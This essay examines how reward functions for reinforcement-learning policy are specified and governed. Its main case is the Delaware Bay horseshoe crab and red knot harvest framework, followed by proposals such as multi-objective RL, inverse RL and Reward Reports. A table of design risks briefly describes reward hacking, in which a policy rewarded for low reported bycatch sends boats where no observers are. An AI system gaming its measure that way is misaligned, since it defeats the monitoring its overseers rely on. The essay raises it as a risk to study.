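where $\eta_f$ and $\eta_k$ lie between 0 and 1 and rise along S-shaped curves with the numbers of female crabs and of knots. If $\eta_f$ is 0.6 and $\eta_k$ is 0.2, the rule allows 142,800 females. If the knots became so scarce that $\eta_k$ was practically zero, the crabs alone would still justify 126,000. Curves of this kind never quite reach zero either, so the rule can't recommend a complete ban.

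The reward for a year is

$$r = u_h + u_k + u_h u_k$$

Here $u_h$ is the utility of the crab harvest and $u_k$ the utility of the knots, both between 0 and 1. Harvest utility is the value of the catch as a share of the most valuable catch allowed. With $F$ females and $M$ males, and a female worth two males,

$$u_h = \frac{2F + M}{2 \times 210{,}000 + 500{,}000}$$

Knot utility is zero up to 73,710 birds (90 per cent of 81,900), then rises in a straight line to 1 at 81,900.

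The modellers kept several numbers from 2009, including the target for knots, the two-to-one value ratio and the largest possible catches. But they did not convene the stakeholders again. According to ASMFC's *Recommendations for Reviewing Reward, Utility, and Harvest Policy Functions* (2025), they based the utility functions on their own interpretation of what stakeholders had said for the first framework. For a time they used a utility curve for knots that rose steadily from zero birds to 81,900. The technical committees went back to the steep version because it was closer to the old switch.

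Wendy Walsh of the US Fish and Wildlife Service, a member of the modelling subcommittee, wrote a dissent. She accepted most of the technical changes but argued that the old thresholds were value judgements, which the subcommittee shouldn't discard as part of a technical update. She wanted a broad group of stakeholders to consider the new functions first. The majority replied that its meetings were open to the public, that the committees included people with different interests, and that reviving the switch would produce a simple harvest rule instead of adaptive management. It also calculated that, with newer crab estimates, the old switch would have allowed the maximum female catch in 2013, 2016 and 2017.

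Walsh seems right about the procedure. But a passage she quotes from the 2009 report attributes the exact thresholds to the "collective judgment" of the technical committees, biologists and modellers. Expert opinion and stakeholder values were already hard to separate in the version she was defending.

The independent reviewers agreed that the form of these functions is a value judgement and urged the modellers to consider whether it matched the views of 2009. Unlike Walsh, they attributed the change in advice to the reward function rather than the knot curve, because the reward function allows female harvest even when knot utility is zero. The old framework gave female crabs no value when there were too few knots, whereas the new one still counts the crabs' value and adds nothing to the score for the knots.

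### What the formula rewards

These are the scores for a single year under the 2021 functions:

| Harvest | Knots in the bay | $u_h$ | $u_k$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 500,000 males | 50,000 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 500,000 males, 175,000 females | 50,000 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |
| None | 81,900 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 500,000 males | 81,900 | 0.54 | 1 | 2.09 |
| 500,000 males, 175,000 females | 81,900 | 0.92 | 1 | 2.85 |

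The product term encourages balance, because adding the females to the harvest raises the reward by 0.38 when knots are scarce and by twice as much when they have reached the target. But a full harvest with no knots scores 1, the same as a bay with 81,900 knots and no fishery.

About 46,000 knots stopped in the bay in 2024, far below the point where the curve starts to rise. A fall from 45,000 to 20,000 would not have changed that year's reward. It would have mattered later, because a smaller flock takes longer to reach 73,710 and the program gives distant years full weight. Under the steadily rising curve that the committees rejected, the same fall would have immediately lowered the reward by about 0.47, with a full male-only harvest. The committees, trying to stay close to the 2009 values, chose the curve that gave present-day birds no immediate value. It was safe for the old switch not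 to respond to changes in bird numbers because it kept female harvest at zero in the meantime.

The 2021 revision also changed the framework's written objective, under which managers should now ensure that crab numbers are not slowing the knots' recovery. The reward is a sum, so enough harvest can make up for a slightly slower recovery, even though the objective reads like a limit. Walsh made the related argument that even a small slowing would contradict the objective.

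### The board's refusal

The ASMFC's horseshoe crab board, which represents the states and federal agencies, accepted the revised framework for use in January 2022. Since November 2022 it has refused to allow female harvest, although the model's recommended harvest has continued to include a limited number of females. At the October 2025 meeting, the recommended harvest for 2026 was 500,000 males and 175,000 females, according to ASMFC's *Proceedings of the Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission Horseshoe Crab Management Board* (2026). The board set the quota at 500,000 males and no females for both 2026 and 2027. To make up for the females, it gave Maryland and Virginia two extra males for each female.

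The females in question were about 0.9 per cent of the estimated 19.4 million in the Delaware Bay population. At the natural death rate the modellers assume, roughly a quarter of those would die in a year without any fishing. John Clark of Delaware, who proposed the quota, called the model excellent science and said fishers had sacrificed for years to let the crabs recover. But he also said people on the conservation side were "very alarmed" by the thought of any female harvest, and he wanted time to work their concerns into the utility functions. Joe Cimino of New Jersey, which has banned the bait harvest since 2008, supported the motion without promising to accept female harvest later. Some members wanted to add 2028 as well, but Clark thought a deadline would get the work on the utility functions done, and the proposal lost by ten votes to four.

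The model influenced the board's discussion but didn't dictate its decision. Members debated whether and when to accept the model's figure for females, and nobody at that meeting proposed a figure of their own. The board had also heard from the public, and its members knew what their own states would tolerate.

### Who set the new numbers

The review Clark was waiting for began with a workshop in July 2024, which recommended revising the reward and utility functions with help from stakeholders. In 2025 the modelling subcommittee listed seven things that could change, including the value ratio, the weights on crabs and knots, and the shape of the knot curve. It asked for an outside facilitator to reduce bias and increase trust. One member also pointed out that fishers lose a day's work to attend workshops, while some other people attend as part of their job.

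The ASMFC hired Compass Resource Management, a Canadian consultancy, whose *Delaware Bay Horseshoe Crab Adaptive Resource Management Framework Stakeholder Engagement Final Report* (2026) describes the process. Fourteen people represented six groups: three bait fishers, two bait dealers, two people from biomedical companies, three from ecosystem conservation groups, two from horseshoe crab conservation and two from shorebird conservation. They took online lessons about the model, met for two days in Maryland in January 2026, and held a final meeting in April.

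The facilitators ruled some matters out of scope from the start. ASMFC's *Horseshoe Crab Adaptive Resource Management in the Delaware Bay Region* (2026), the slides for the board's meeting on 5 May, lists these as the population science, the basic structure of the framework and past management decisions. Excluding them was a clear use of agenda-setting power, though there was a practical case for it, since the fourteen participants could hardly have rebuilt two population models in two days. They raised scientific concerns but couldn't change the model to address them.

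The recommendations came from different people:

| Part of the specification | Before | Recommended in 2026 | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a female, in males | 2 | 2.65 | Five bait fishers and dealers |
| Largest possible catch | 500,000 males, 210,000 females | No change | Nobody; the group couldn't agree on a change |
| Number of female crabs below which no females may be caught | None | 7 million | Members of the technical committees |
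| Knot utility | Zero to 73,710 birds, 1 from 81,900 | A more gradual curve | Seven people from the conservation groups |
| Reward | $u_h + u_k + u_h u_k$ | No change | Existing formula, with one stakeholder opposed |

To set the value ratio, the facilitators asked how many males one female would be worth in the bait market over the next five years. The biomedical participants said one, because the companies get as much blood from a male as from a female. The fishers and dealers gave best estimates of about 2 to 3. Everyone then agreed to use the fishers' and dealers' median, 2.65, because this part of the reward concerns only bait.

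Answering that question mostly means forecasting prices, so the people who buy and sell bait were the right ones to ask. But the answer also affects the birds. With a ratio of 2.65, a full male-only harvest scores 0.47 instead of 0.54, while each female counts about 15 per cent more towards the reward. The gain from adding 175,000 females to the harvest rises from 0.38 to 0.44. The whole group approved this technical-looking update, which makes female harvest somewhat more attractive unless the other changes offset it.

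A live female crab still has no value in the reward. This is like setting $w$, the value of a fish left in the sea, to zero in the small fishery discussed earlier. One suggestion at the workshop was to add a term for uncaught females, whose eggs also feed fish in the bay. Others wanted terms for habitat or other shorebirds, or a greater weight on the knots. ASMFC and technical staff answered that any new term had to be measurable, predictable by a model and within the framework's scope. ASMFC's *Committee Recommendations on Utility, Reward, and Harvest Policy Functions* (2026) adds that new factors would need more data and modelling, and another peer review.

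Those are reasonable grounds for leaving out habitat, at least for now. They are weaker grounds for leaving out female crabs, because the framework already estimates their number every year and simulates it into the future. Adding a term for them would require some modelling and a decision about its weight, but apparently no new survey. Giving the knots more weight would require no new data. The facilitators asked whether everyone could agree to that, and most participants ended up content with the existing formula.

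As a result, nobody worked out how many knots are worth how many crabs. The fishers and dealers valued females against males, and the conservationists rated different numbers of knots, yet the formula gives the two scales equal weight. The effect of that weighting depends on how many birds count as a full score. If full satisfaction required 152,900 birds, the highest number in the exercise, instead of 81,900, an extra 10,000 knots would add about 0.07 to knot utility on average, down from 0.12, with the same weight in the formula. The simulated flock would also hardly ever reach the full score, because the 2021 simulator stops the knots from recruiting young birds once they reach 150,000.

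The list of actions also stayed the same. The framework only recommends a bait harvest, so its options don't include bleeding fewer crabs or restoring a beach. According to the modellers' figures, the bait fishery took about 10,000 females of Delaware Bay origin in 2018, while bleeding killed an estimated 32,000 females along the whole Atlantic coast. The share of those 32,000 that came from Delaware Bay is confidential.

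### Averages and medians

Seven people from the conservation groups rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how satisfied they would be with different numbers of red knots. The facilitators first asked the question in general terms, then asked it again about the year 2050 and reminded everyone that the current number was roughly 40,000 to 50,000. Participants thought the second version captured their views better, especially their wish to avoid any fall from present levels. The group agreed to use the average of the second set of answers.

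The modelling team later built the curve from medians instead. It took the middle answer at each of five bird numbers and joined up the points. Seven invented scores for a flock of 45,000 show how much this can matter:

5, 10, 10, 20, 50, 70, 80

For a flock of 45,000, the average score is 35 and the median is 20. Suppose all seven people give a flock of 20,000 a score of zero. If the flock falls from 45,000 to 20,000 during a full male-only harvest, the year's reward drops by 0.52 with the average and by 0.29 with the median, using the new value ratio. But if everyone gives 152,900 birds a score of 100, growth from 45,000 to that number adds 80 points of satisfaction with the median and 65 with the average. The median can also be higher than the average, as with scores of 20, 30, 50, 80, 90, 90 and 95, which have a median of 80 and an average of 65.

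A median is harder to manipulate than an average. If the person who answered 80 changes it to 100, the average rises to about 38 but the median stays at 20. For the same reason, the median doesn't reflect how strongly the people at either end feel. That seems acceptable for the price of bait, where an extreme answer may just be a bad forecast, but less clearly right for satisfaction, where it may accurately reflect what somebody cares about.

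The modellers disclosed the change in April, when they showed the group the finished curve and how they had built it. All eight people who answered the poll accepted the curve, but none chose the stronger option, "endorse".

### Disputes over values and disputes over biology

In April the facilitators also asked whether participants would support using the framework's recommendations even if these included female harvest. Three endorsed this, five accepted it and three opposed it. Compass Resource Management reports that none of the three opponents explained their vote in the poll. In earlier discussions, some participants had wanted a more precautionary approach or evidence of a thriving ecosystem, while others distrusted the science.

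A new utility curve can address only the first kind of objection, and even then it may not change the advice much. The model links the yearly survival of adult knots to the number of female crabs like this:

$$\ln\frac{\phi}{1-\phi} = \mu + 0.37\,\log_{10} C + \dots$$

Here $\phi$ is the share of adult knots that survive the year, $C$ is the number of female crabs, $\mu$ is a constant, and the dots stand for snow in the Arctic, the timing of spawning and chance. Average survival is 93 per cent. In the modellers' simulations, going from no bait harvest to the maximum reduced the long-run number of crabs by only 5 or 6 per cent. By this formula, a 6 per cent drop in crabs would kill about 30 more knots a year out of 46,000, or about 50 at the top of the modellers' uncertainty range for the crab effect.

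These numbers are small compared with a gain of around 0.4 in the reward every year. If the model's biology is right, the program would stop recommending female harvest only if the knot curve were very steep or the weights very lopsided. Better utility functions won't correct the biology if it is wrong. The review covered only values, so it left out the biology, which probably does the most to determine the model's recommendations.

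Critics have concentrated on that part. Kevin Shoemaker, a population ecologist who examined the model for conservation groups, objected that it would predict no decline in knots even if the crab population collapsed. The formula above shows why he was worried, since a tenfold fall in female crabs lowers yearly survival only from 93 to about 90 per cent. The modellers answer objections about very low crab numbers by saying that they fitted the model to historical data and that crab numbers in their simulations never come near zero. This is a fair reply about what the model is for, but it also means that the model is a poor guide to how bad a collapse would be, which a cautious person might want to know before allowing any female harvest.

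The modellers had tried to update an older model that linked the birds' survival to their weight gain in the bay. With newer data it gave unstable results that contradicted their expectations, and they abandoned it. The reviewers considered the replacement a significant improvement. They agreed with the modellers that the existing egg counts from New Jersey beaches may be misleading, but recommended more research on how egg numbers relate to the birds.

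The crab estimates have also been disputed. Walsh wanted to give more weight to a Virginia Tech trawl survey, the only one designed to count horseshoe crabs. Using the weights from an earlier assessment would have lowered the 2019 estimate from 9.8 to 8.7 million females. The majority answered that this survey probably undercounts, because its nets miss some crabs and it doesn't cover the inside of the bay. Walsh gave sound technical reasons, but she added that her weighting would support a "risk-averse approach". On Douglas's view, discussed earlier, a wish to avoid risk could justify demanding stronger evidence before allowing harvest, but it isn't evidence that there are fewer crabs.

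In 2022 the same survey recorded no newly mature females. The modellers concluded that the crew had probably misclassified them as immature, and estimated their number from the young males caught a year earlier. Later catches returned to more reasonable levels after the crew changed its procedure, which supports the correction. People who already distrusted the model could still find it suspicious that the modellers had replaced a count of zero with a positive estimate.

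The biomedical companies' secrecy hasn't helped trust either, though it seems to have made little difference to the estimates. The companies refused to release their figures for Delaware Bay, so the modellers used deaths along the whole coast while developing the framework. Assuming that bleeding killed no crabs changed the 2019 estimate of the number of females by less than 1 per cent.

Values and biology are hardest to separate in the new threshold of 7 million female crabs. The stakeholders asked for a population below which nobody could catch females, but didn't name a number. Members of the technical committees each proposed one after looking at a list of benchmarks, and the committees took the median. Two stakeholders at first opposed it as too low, since the population could fall by about 63 per cent before the ban applied. In a second poll on whether to adopt the threshold for now,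 one person endorsed it and eight accepted it. At least two of the eight wanted a process to consider a higher number soon.

The threshold looks much stricter against one of the benchmarks, the model's prediction that the female population will eventually settle at about 7.8 million even without a bait harvest. That is far below the 19.4 million estimated for 2024. If the prediction is right, the population will often be close to the 7 million threshold, and an ordinary run of bad years will stop the female harvest. If the population instead stays near its present size, the threshold will hardly ever matter. Two people with the same attitude to risk could therefore disagree about whether 7 million is too low, depending on which population size they expect.

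### What adoption would take

The recommendations went to the board on 5 May 2026. Before they can take effect, the modellers have to add the new functions to the program and run it again, which will take an estimated three to four months, according to the slides for that meeting. The board can then begin a formal amendment to the management plan, which requires a draft, thirty days of public comment and a final vote. Unless two thirds of the board agree to reopen the existing decision, the catch limit for 2027 remains 500,000 males, plus the extra males for Maryland and Virginia, and no females.

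## Ways to share or check the choice

In Delaware Bay, fishers and conservationists changed parts of a reward function, while the modellers kept control of the population models and the list of actions. Any proposal for sharing a specification must similarly settle which parts other people can change. Some methods let officials choose among finished policies, and others learn the reward from people other than the developer. Still others leave every choice with the developer but require her to explain it to people who can object.

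### A choice of policies

Multi-objective RL, as noted earlier, keeps a separate total for each objective. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, describe the usual set-up as a Markov decision process with $n$ reward functions. Each policy π then has a list of scores, $J_1(\pi), \dots, J_n(\pi)$. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if there is no other policy π′ with

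$$J_i(\pi') \ge J_i(\pi) \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad J_k(\pi') > J_k(\pi) \text{ for some } k$$

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Officials can ignore policies that don't meet this test, because each has an alternative that does better on at least one objective and no worse on the others.

Take three policies for the small fishery discussed earlier, starting from a stock of 50 units:

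| Policy | Long-run yearly catch | Fish left in the sea | First year's catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the stock grow to 62.5 | 9.4 | 62.5 | 0 |
| Hold the stock at 50 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Fish the stock down to 25 | 7.5 | 25 | 35 |

If the objectives are long-run catch and fish left in the sea, only the top two policies are Pareto-optimal. Officials can see that leaving 12.5 more units of fish in the sea reduces the catch by about 0.6 units a year, and they can decide whether that is worth it without assigning weights to the objectives. They are not shown the policy of fishing the stock down, because it is worse than the other two on both objectives.

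But a crew with a boat loan due this year might want that policy among the options. If the developer adds the first year's catch as an objective, all three policies become Pareto-optimal. So the method lets officials choose the weights, but the developer still chooses the objectives, states, actions and simulator.

Adding every objective that anyone proposes can leave too many policies to choose from. If 100 policies had unrelated scores on every objective, about 5 of them would be Pareto-optimal with two objectives and about 44 with five. Somebody would then have to decide which of them to present. The developer's search method can also leave out options. If she trains one policy for each of several sets of weights, she will miss compromises like the dam schedule that scored 4 for power and 4 for fish, which is Pareto-optimal even though no set of weights selects it.

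A multi-objective method doesn't necessarily give anyone a choice. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use two reward functions, one for a program's own task and one for ethics, and combine them so that ethics always takes priority. Their example is a simulated commuter who finds garbage in the way. Throwing it aside is quick but may hit someone, while carrying it to a bin takes longer. Putting ethics first is easy to accept in that case, but in a fishery somebody would have to decide whether the ethical objective is feeding a village or sparing birds.

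### Learning the reward from past behaviour

*Inverse RL* infers a reward from behaviour. An analyst supplies a record of what managers did in each state and a model of how the environment responds, and the program searches for a reward under which those actions would have been best. Chapman and colleagues suggested in 2023 that this could help align a formal reward with people's real values, but added that the underlying issues are "social and normative at their core".

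The main technical difficulty is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero in every state makes every policy equally good, so it fits any record. Multiplying a reward by ten doesn't change which policies are best. The developer therefore has to give the algorithm a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit, such as preferring the one under which the recorded actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin.

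The small fishery has this problem because its best stock depends only on the gap between the discount rate and the value of living fish. A manager who has held the stock at 37.5 units for decades may use a discount rate of 10 per cent and place no value on living fish, or use a rate of 15 per cent and place a value of 0.05 on each living unit. Managers with these different values would agree about the quota but not about a hatchery that takes ten years to pay off, because a benefit ten years away counts for 39 per cent of its size at the lower rate and 25 per cent at the higher one.

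The answer also depends on the simulator. If the analyst thinks the fish multiply half as fast as they really do, she will misjudge the manager's values, inferring a gap of 0.05 instead of 0.10.

Past harvests also reflect who had power. An inverse RL program trained on the heavy catches of Argentine hake described earlier would probably infer that Argentina cared little about future fish. But weak enforcement or successful lobbying would produce the same record, and people who never held a quota would barely appear in it. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues point out that learning from observed behaviour may align a program with human habits without making it ethical. Even well-documented decisions can be ambiguous. The Delaware Bay board's refusals to allow a female harvest could reflect members' concern for the birds or their distrust of the model.

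With inverse RL, only people whose behaviour is in the data can influence the reward, and the developer still decides whose data to use. The method seems more useful for raising questions than for settling them. An agency could calculate the value its past quotas imply for a living fish, publish the figure, and ask whether anybody wants to defend it. People could debate the $380 million price implied by the humpback chub limit in the same way.

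### Rewards from conversation, and from invented stakeholders

People can also say what they value, and a language model can turn their words into a reward. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that does this. A person comments on each of a few examples of a program's behaviour. The language model guesses which features she is judging by, suggests others, and asks whether they matter to her. It then shows her the example it is least certain about and asks her to explain her judgement of that one too. The language model then serves as her personal reward function. It uses the whole conversation to judge each new example and answers yes or no.

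Twenty-one people at the University of Waterloo in Canada, more than half of them unfamiliar with RL, used it to define "respectful" behaviour in a simulated orchard. Four characters each owned a quarter of the orchard, a six-by-six grid containing apples and garbage, and participants judged the one rewarded for picking apples. The participants disagreed a great deal. They used twelve criteria in total, and only two people used the same set.

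The learned rewards matched a participant's own judgements 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A version without the reflective questions scored 59 per cent. A neural network trained separately for each person also scored 59 per cent, although it used thirty labelled examples and the conversation used only four. A single network trained on everybody's answers scored 48 per cent, no better than guessing.

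In a second study, nine participants decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The conversation again did better than the version without reflection, by 65 per cent to 53, though the gap is not very reliable with so few people. These participants agreed with each other more, and ordinary neural networks trained on thirty examples per person reached 77 to 79 per cent. Conversation seems most useful where people disagree and have little time. The conversations took sixteen to eighteen minutes on average.

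A reward that gets a person's own judgments wrong about a third of the time is not yet accurate enough to set a quota. The language model also influenced what people said they valued, since several participants revised their idea of respect after it suggested new criteria. Blair and colleagues regard this as helpful reflection, and often it probably is, because people may not know what they think until they see a case. But if the language model keeps suggesting property boundaries and never mentions sharing, fewer people will think of sharing. Whoever chose and prompted the language model then has a little of the world-making power discussed earlier. The developer also still controls the states, the actions and the simulator, and somebody still has to combine the personal rewards.

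*Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) gives each stakeholder a reward function that scores outcomes from 0 to 1, then combines the scores using various rules for compromise. The choice of rule can change which plan is selected. Suppose one harvest plan scores 0.9 for trawler owners and 0.3 for a village, and another scores 0.5 for each. Adding the scores favours the first plan, as does multiplying them (0.27 against 0.25), but a rule that protects whoever is worst off favours the second.

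Their system tests several such rules, scores each one on measures such as accuracy and equal treatment of groups, and selects the rule with the highest weighted total. Users supply the weights for these measures, so they can still disagree about weights when choosing a rule. The common scale also hides a judgement about how losses compare, because a company that could lose 2 per cent of its profit and a family that could lose its food may both score their worst outcome as 0.

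Vineis and colleagues tested the system on loan applications, with a bank, an applicant and a regulator as stakeholders, and on home visits to infants, with a healthcare provider, a policy maker and a parent. In the loan test, purely predictive methods did well on accuracy, while the compromise rules did better on fairness and across all measures combined. No real stakeholders took part; the researchers wrote the reward functions themselves, based on what such people typically want, and added random noise. They also treated each decision as independent, whereas a fishery's quota this year affects what is possible next year. Finally, they assumed that stakeholders answer honestly, but a trawler owner who knows that the system protects the worst off has a strong incentive to say that any cut would ruin him.

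Only the last of these three experiments, *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (Gao, 2025), concerned an environmental problem. It turned flood protection in Tatsumi, a low-lying part of Tokyo, into a board game. Four simulated stakeholders, with preset weights that ranged from altruistic to self-interested, took turns building houses, offices, parks and flood barriers on a map based on the district in the 1980s. After RL training, they averaged 452.1 points over 10,000 simulated runs, compared with 357.3 for players who moved at random. Flood resistance and greenery were higher than under random play, while density and "vitality" were lower.

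Beating random moves is an easy test to pass. One typical game ended with 427 points, while the real district of 2025 scores 288 under the same formula, but Tokyo's planners were not trying to maximize that score. The software lets a person take over the role of one stakeholder, which could help residents see what each stakeholder gives up. Gao had not yet run a full-scale study with human participants.

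The experiment with real people used an orchard and car crashes, and the flood experiment used invented residents. The Delaware Bay workshops, which used questionnaires and hired facilitators, are still better evidence than either experiment of what happens when people with something at stake set an environmental reward.

### Who takes part

In their 2022 paper, Chapman and colleagues put participation first among their recommendations. They suggest focus groups, interviews, surveys and participatory mapping, in which residents mark the places they use. Participation is useful in practice because villagers can point out a subsistence catch that the model omits. They also have a moral claim to help decide what the quota is for, since they have to live with it. Asking them early helps in RL because changing the reward usually means training the program again.

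Critics of participation mostly object to how organisers do it. Vineis and colleagues summarise several complaints, among them "participation washing", in which a consultation makes a decision look shared when it isn't. Michael Feffer and colleagues found that many machine learning projects collect people's preferences once and never build them into the system's decisions or governance. Maas and Inglés want affected people to have enforceable power over monitoring, changing and auditing a system after launch. A simple test for tokenism is to ask, before the first meeting, which lines of the specification participants can change and who can reverse those changes.

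Participation also takes time, which, as in Delaware Bay, fishers can spare less easily than people who attend as part of their job. If the organisers pay nobody, they will tend to hear from people whose employers benefit from their attendance. Paying participants helps, but the expense recurs because a village's preferences may change over a decade. Vineis and colleagues hope to simulate a participatory process for each new decision, using preferences that people have already given. That would be cheap, but the simulation could not capture a villager changing her mind or walking out in protest.

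Before any of this, organisers have to decide whom to invite. They usually choose the people they think a decision will affect, and they may base that judgment partly on the model. If the model includes only one fleet, nobody will learn from its results that there is also a village to invite.

Future people and other species can't take part in defining the problem. In Delaware Bay, conservationists rated how satisfied they would be with different numbers of red knots, which is a reasonable stand-in for the birds' own view. Some governments have created offices to represent such groups. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who can review what public bodies do and recommend changes but can't overrule them. New Zealand gave the Whanganui River legal personhood in 2017, with two guardians to speak for it, one nominated by the Crown and one by Māori tribes with interests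 in the river.

An office like this could control one item in a specification, such as the discount factor or the minimum stock. That would probably protect future people better than giving the office one of fourteen seats at a workshop. Nobody can check what people in 2100 will want from a fishery, but a guardian can argue from what they will almost certainly need, including a surviving fish stock.

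### Mandate, consent and transparency

Suppose a parliament votes for a reward that counts only total catch, and the agency publishes all the code. The resulting policy sends trawlers into the bay, and the village loses most of its fish. The reward is legitimate by the standard of democratic mandate, because elected representatives chose it and voters can remove them. It also meets the standard of transparency, but not that of consent, because the people who lost their food never agreed to it.

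The case for a mandate is that somebody has to settle disagreements, and elections give everyone a say in who does. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a white paper on public policy for RL, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) add a reason not to leave the job to designers. A self-driving car company might try to find the right reward for a city's traffic by adjusting routes and prices and watching how people respond. Gilbert and colleagues object that this would displace the political argument through which people work out what counts as a good outcome before anyone can measure it. But a national majority can easily outvote 400 villagers, and fish also migrate to other countries, whose citizens have no vote in that parliament.

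Consent protects the village better. But if everyone affected must agree, the trawler owners also have a veto, and current practices continue until they agree to a change. In a fishery that is already overfished, that delay could destroy the stock.

Transparency is the least demanding standard for a developer, who can publish a reward that ignores the village, read the village's complaint, and change nothing. The other two standards still depend on it, because a parliament can't really authorise, and villagers can't really consent to, a reward they have never seen.

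For a public fishery, it seems best to take authority from a mandate and to require consent only from people who would lose something they can't replace, such as their food or a sacred place. A trawler company's consent would not be needed if it stood to lose only profit. This is a political judgement, and people who put more weight on property rights will disagree about whose consent is needed.

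### Reward Reports

A developer who publishes thousands of lines of code to be transparent may still tell a fishing cooperative very little. Gilbert and colleagues' white paper proposes *Reward Reports*, which record what a system optimises and why its designers set it up that way. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) provides the template. Its six sections cover who runs the system, what it is meant to achieve, which people and institutions it affects, how the engineers built it, how they tested it, and when they will review it.

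The designers have to answer specific questions, such as where their performance measures came from and how they scaled the different terms of the reward. They also list quantities that somebody will monitor but the reward leaves out, explain why it leaves them out, and say whether people can contest a decision. In the fishery with the forgotten village, somebody could monitor the village's 30-tonne catch. The program still wouldn't be designed to protect that catch, but someone would notice if it fell.

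Engineers already write "model cards", which describe a trained model and its recommended uses. A Reward Report differs mainly in its changelog. The designers return to the document on a fixed schedule, or when something triggers a review, and record what they changed and why. A trigger could be a measurement that crosses a safety threshold, or a request from a stakeholder group with the right to demand an audit. The white paper also recommends that designers record the features and rewards they considered and rejected.

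The reports are supposed to address four design choices, each of which the white paper pairs with a risk. The fishery examples here are only illustrations:

| Design choice | Risk | In a fishery |
|---|---|---|
| How far ahead the program plans | Information flows to people who shouldn't have it | To plan ten years ahead, the program needs crews' private logbooks, which then reach their competitors |
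| What the reward is | Reward hacking, or scoring well in a way nobody wanted | Rewarded for low reported bycatch, the policy sends boats where there are no observers |
| Which states and actions to leave out | Regulatory capture | The agency stops surveying young fish because the program uses only total weight |
| Whether several programs learn at once | Goodhart's law: a measure stops working once others adapt to it | Rival fleets' programs learn to crowd the edge of every closure |

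"Regulatory capture" normally means that an industry controls its regulator. The white paper uses the term for a less deliberate process, in which agencies reorganise their work around the information a dominant system can use. Interconnects' *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems*, a short summary by one of the white paper's writers, describes the planning-horizon risk more simply, as a program shifting harm outside the period it plans for. For example, a fishing policy trained on twenty-year runs may catch all the remaining fish in year twenty.

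The template paper contains four worked examples, none of them environmental: Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens and a traffic-control project called Flow. For BlenderBot 3, Gilbert and colleagues worked with the chatbot's designers and asked, among other things, who could veto its public operation and what behaviour would make the designers take it offline. They also set up a public collection that others can contribute to. The examples show that the form suits very different systems. A better test would be a case in which a report led a developer to change a reward or helped an outsider to challenge one.

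The Delaware Bay case offers some indirect evidence. The fisheries commission there did not use this template, but it published the source of many of its numbers, a curve that its committees had rejected, and a dissent from one of its own modellers. Critics used those documents to argue about particular parts of the reward. The willingness to publish this information probably matters more than the format.

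A Reward Report lets others inspect the whole specification, but the developer still makes every choice. The developer also writes the report and decides which rejected alternatives to mention. Giving a fishing village the right to demand an audit would limit the developer's power more than adding a seventh section to the report would.

### Who answers for a bad policy

Suppose an agency follows a learned policy for ten years, the fish stock collapses, and fishing crews sue the developer for negligence. They would have to show that the collapse was a foreseeable result of the developer's carelessness. Chapman and colleagues argued in 2022 that RL makes this harder. The developer can blame what the program encountered as it learned, and a court might decide that nobody could have foreseen the result. Foreseeability was already difficult to show in environmental cases, such as suits against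 oil companies over climate change. If developers don't expect to be liable, they have less reason to resist a reward that suits their employer.

This argument seems strongest for a program that keeps learning after an agency adopts it, since the officials approved one policy and are now following another. It is weaker for a policy that the developer trains in a simulator and then freezes. She built or chose the simulator, so she largely determined the program's experience. She can also run the frozen policy as often as she likes. If the stock collapses in 300 of 10,000 simulated runs, she can hardly claim that a collapse was unforeseeable. A manager who works from experience leaves no evidence of that kind. Harm to people whom the simulator omits is harder to prove, and a court would have to ask whether a careful developer would have learned of them.

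Gilbert and colleagues hope that Reward Reports will serve as "design receipts" in such cases. A record of the alternatives and their expected effects would make harm more foreseeable and help a court decide whom to blame. The court might blame a designer who failed to record a risk, or an official who read about the risk and adopted the policy anyway. But developers would then have a reason to write vague reports, because any risk they admit to may help someone sue them. A legal duty to report would reduce this problem, as would *strict liability*, under which a producer pays for harm whether or not she was careless.

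Most crews would rather change a quota than win damages years later, so *administrative law*, which governs how public agencies make decisions, may matter more to them. The white paper quotes the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe's principle that "the more serious and consequential a decision the greater the need to give ...". An agency that can say only that a program recommended the quota has given little reason for it. The white paper also discusses a proposal by Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz that American courts treat some private AI systems as part of the government when they do its work. A vendor's system would then have to respect the same constitutional rights as the agency that bought it.

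Besides participation, Chapman and colleagues recommend keeping environmental data and algorithms open and publicly managed, with open-source requirements for automated decisions. They also call for clearer channels of responsibility, but leave these mostly to experts in environmental law and algorithm auditing. This recommendation is the least developed, but without such channels, an outsider who finds a fault in a published reward may have nobody to report it to.

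Defenders of RL can reply that human managers are also hard to hold to account. Chapman and colleagues themselves noted in 2023 that management by rule of thumb suffers from drifting goals, staff turnover and political pressure. A manager who sets quotas from experience may never have said how much catch she would give up for another thousand birds. An RL developer has to put that trade-off into the reward before training starts, and Gilbert and colleagues observe that designers using RL must state explicitly what they are optimising. In Delaware Bay, somebody had written down a curve that stayed at zero up to 73,710 birds, so critics could object to it.

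The reply is convincing for the reward but much less so for the rest. A manager can explain under questioning why she cut this year's quota, but the developer of a large neural network may be able to show only what it recommended and what it was rewarded for in training. The simulator may also run to thousands of lines of code, even if the reward fits on one. And an agency could get the benefit without RL by requiring its managers to write down their objectives and the trade-offs they would accept, publishing the document, and continuing to set quotas by hand.
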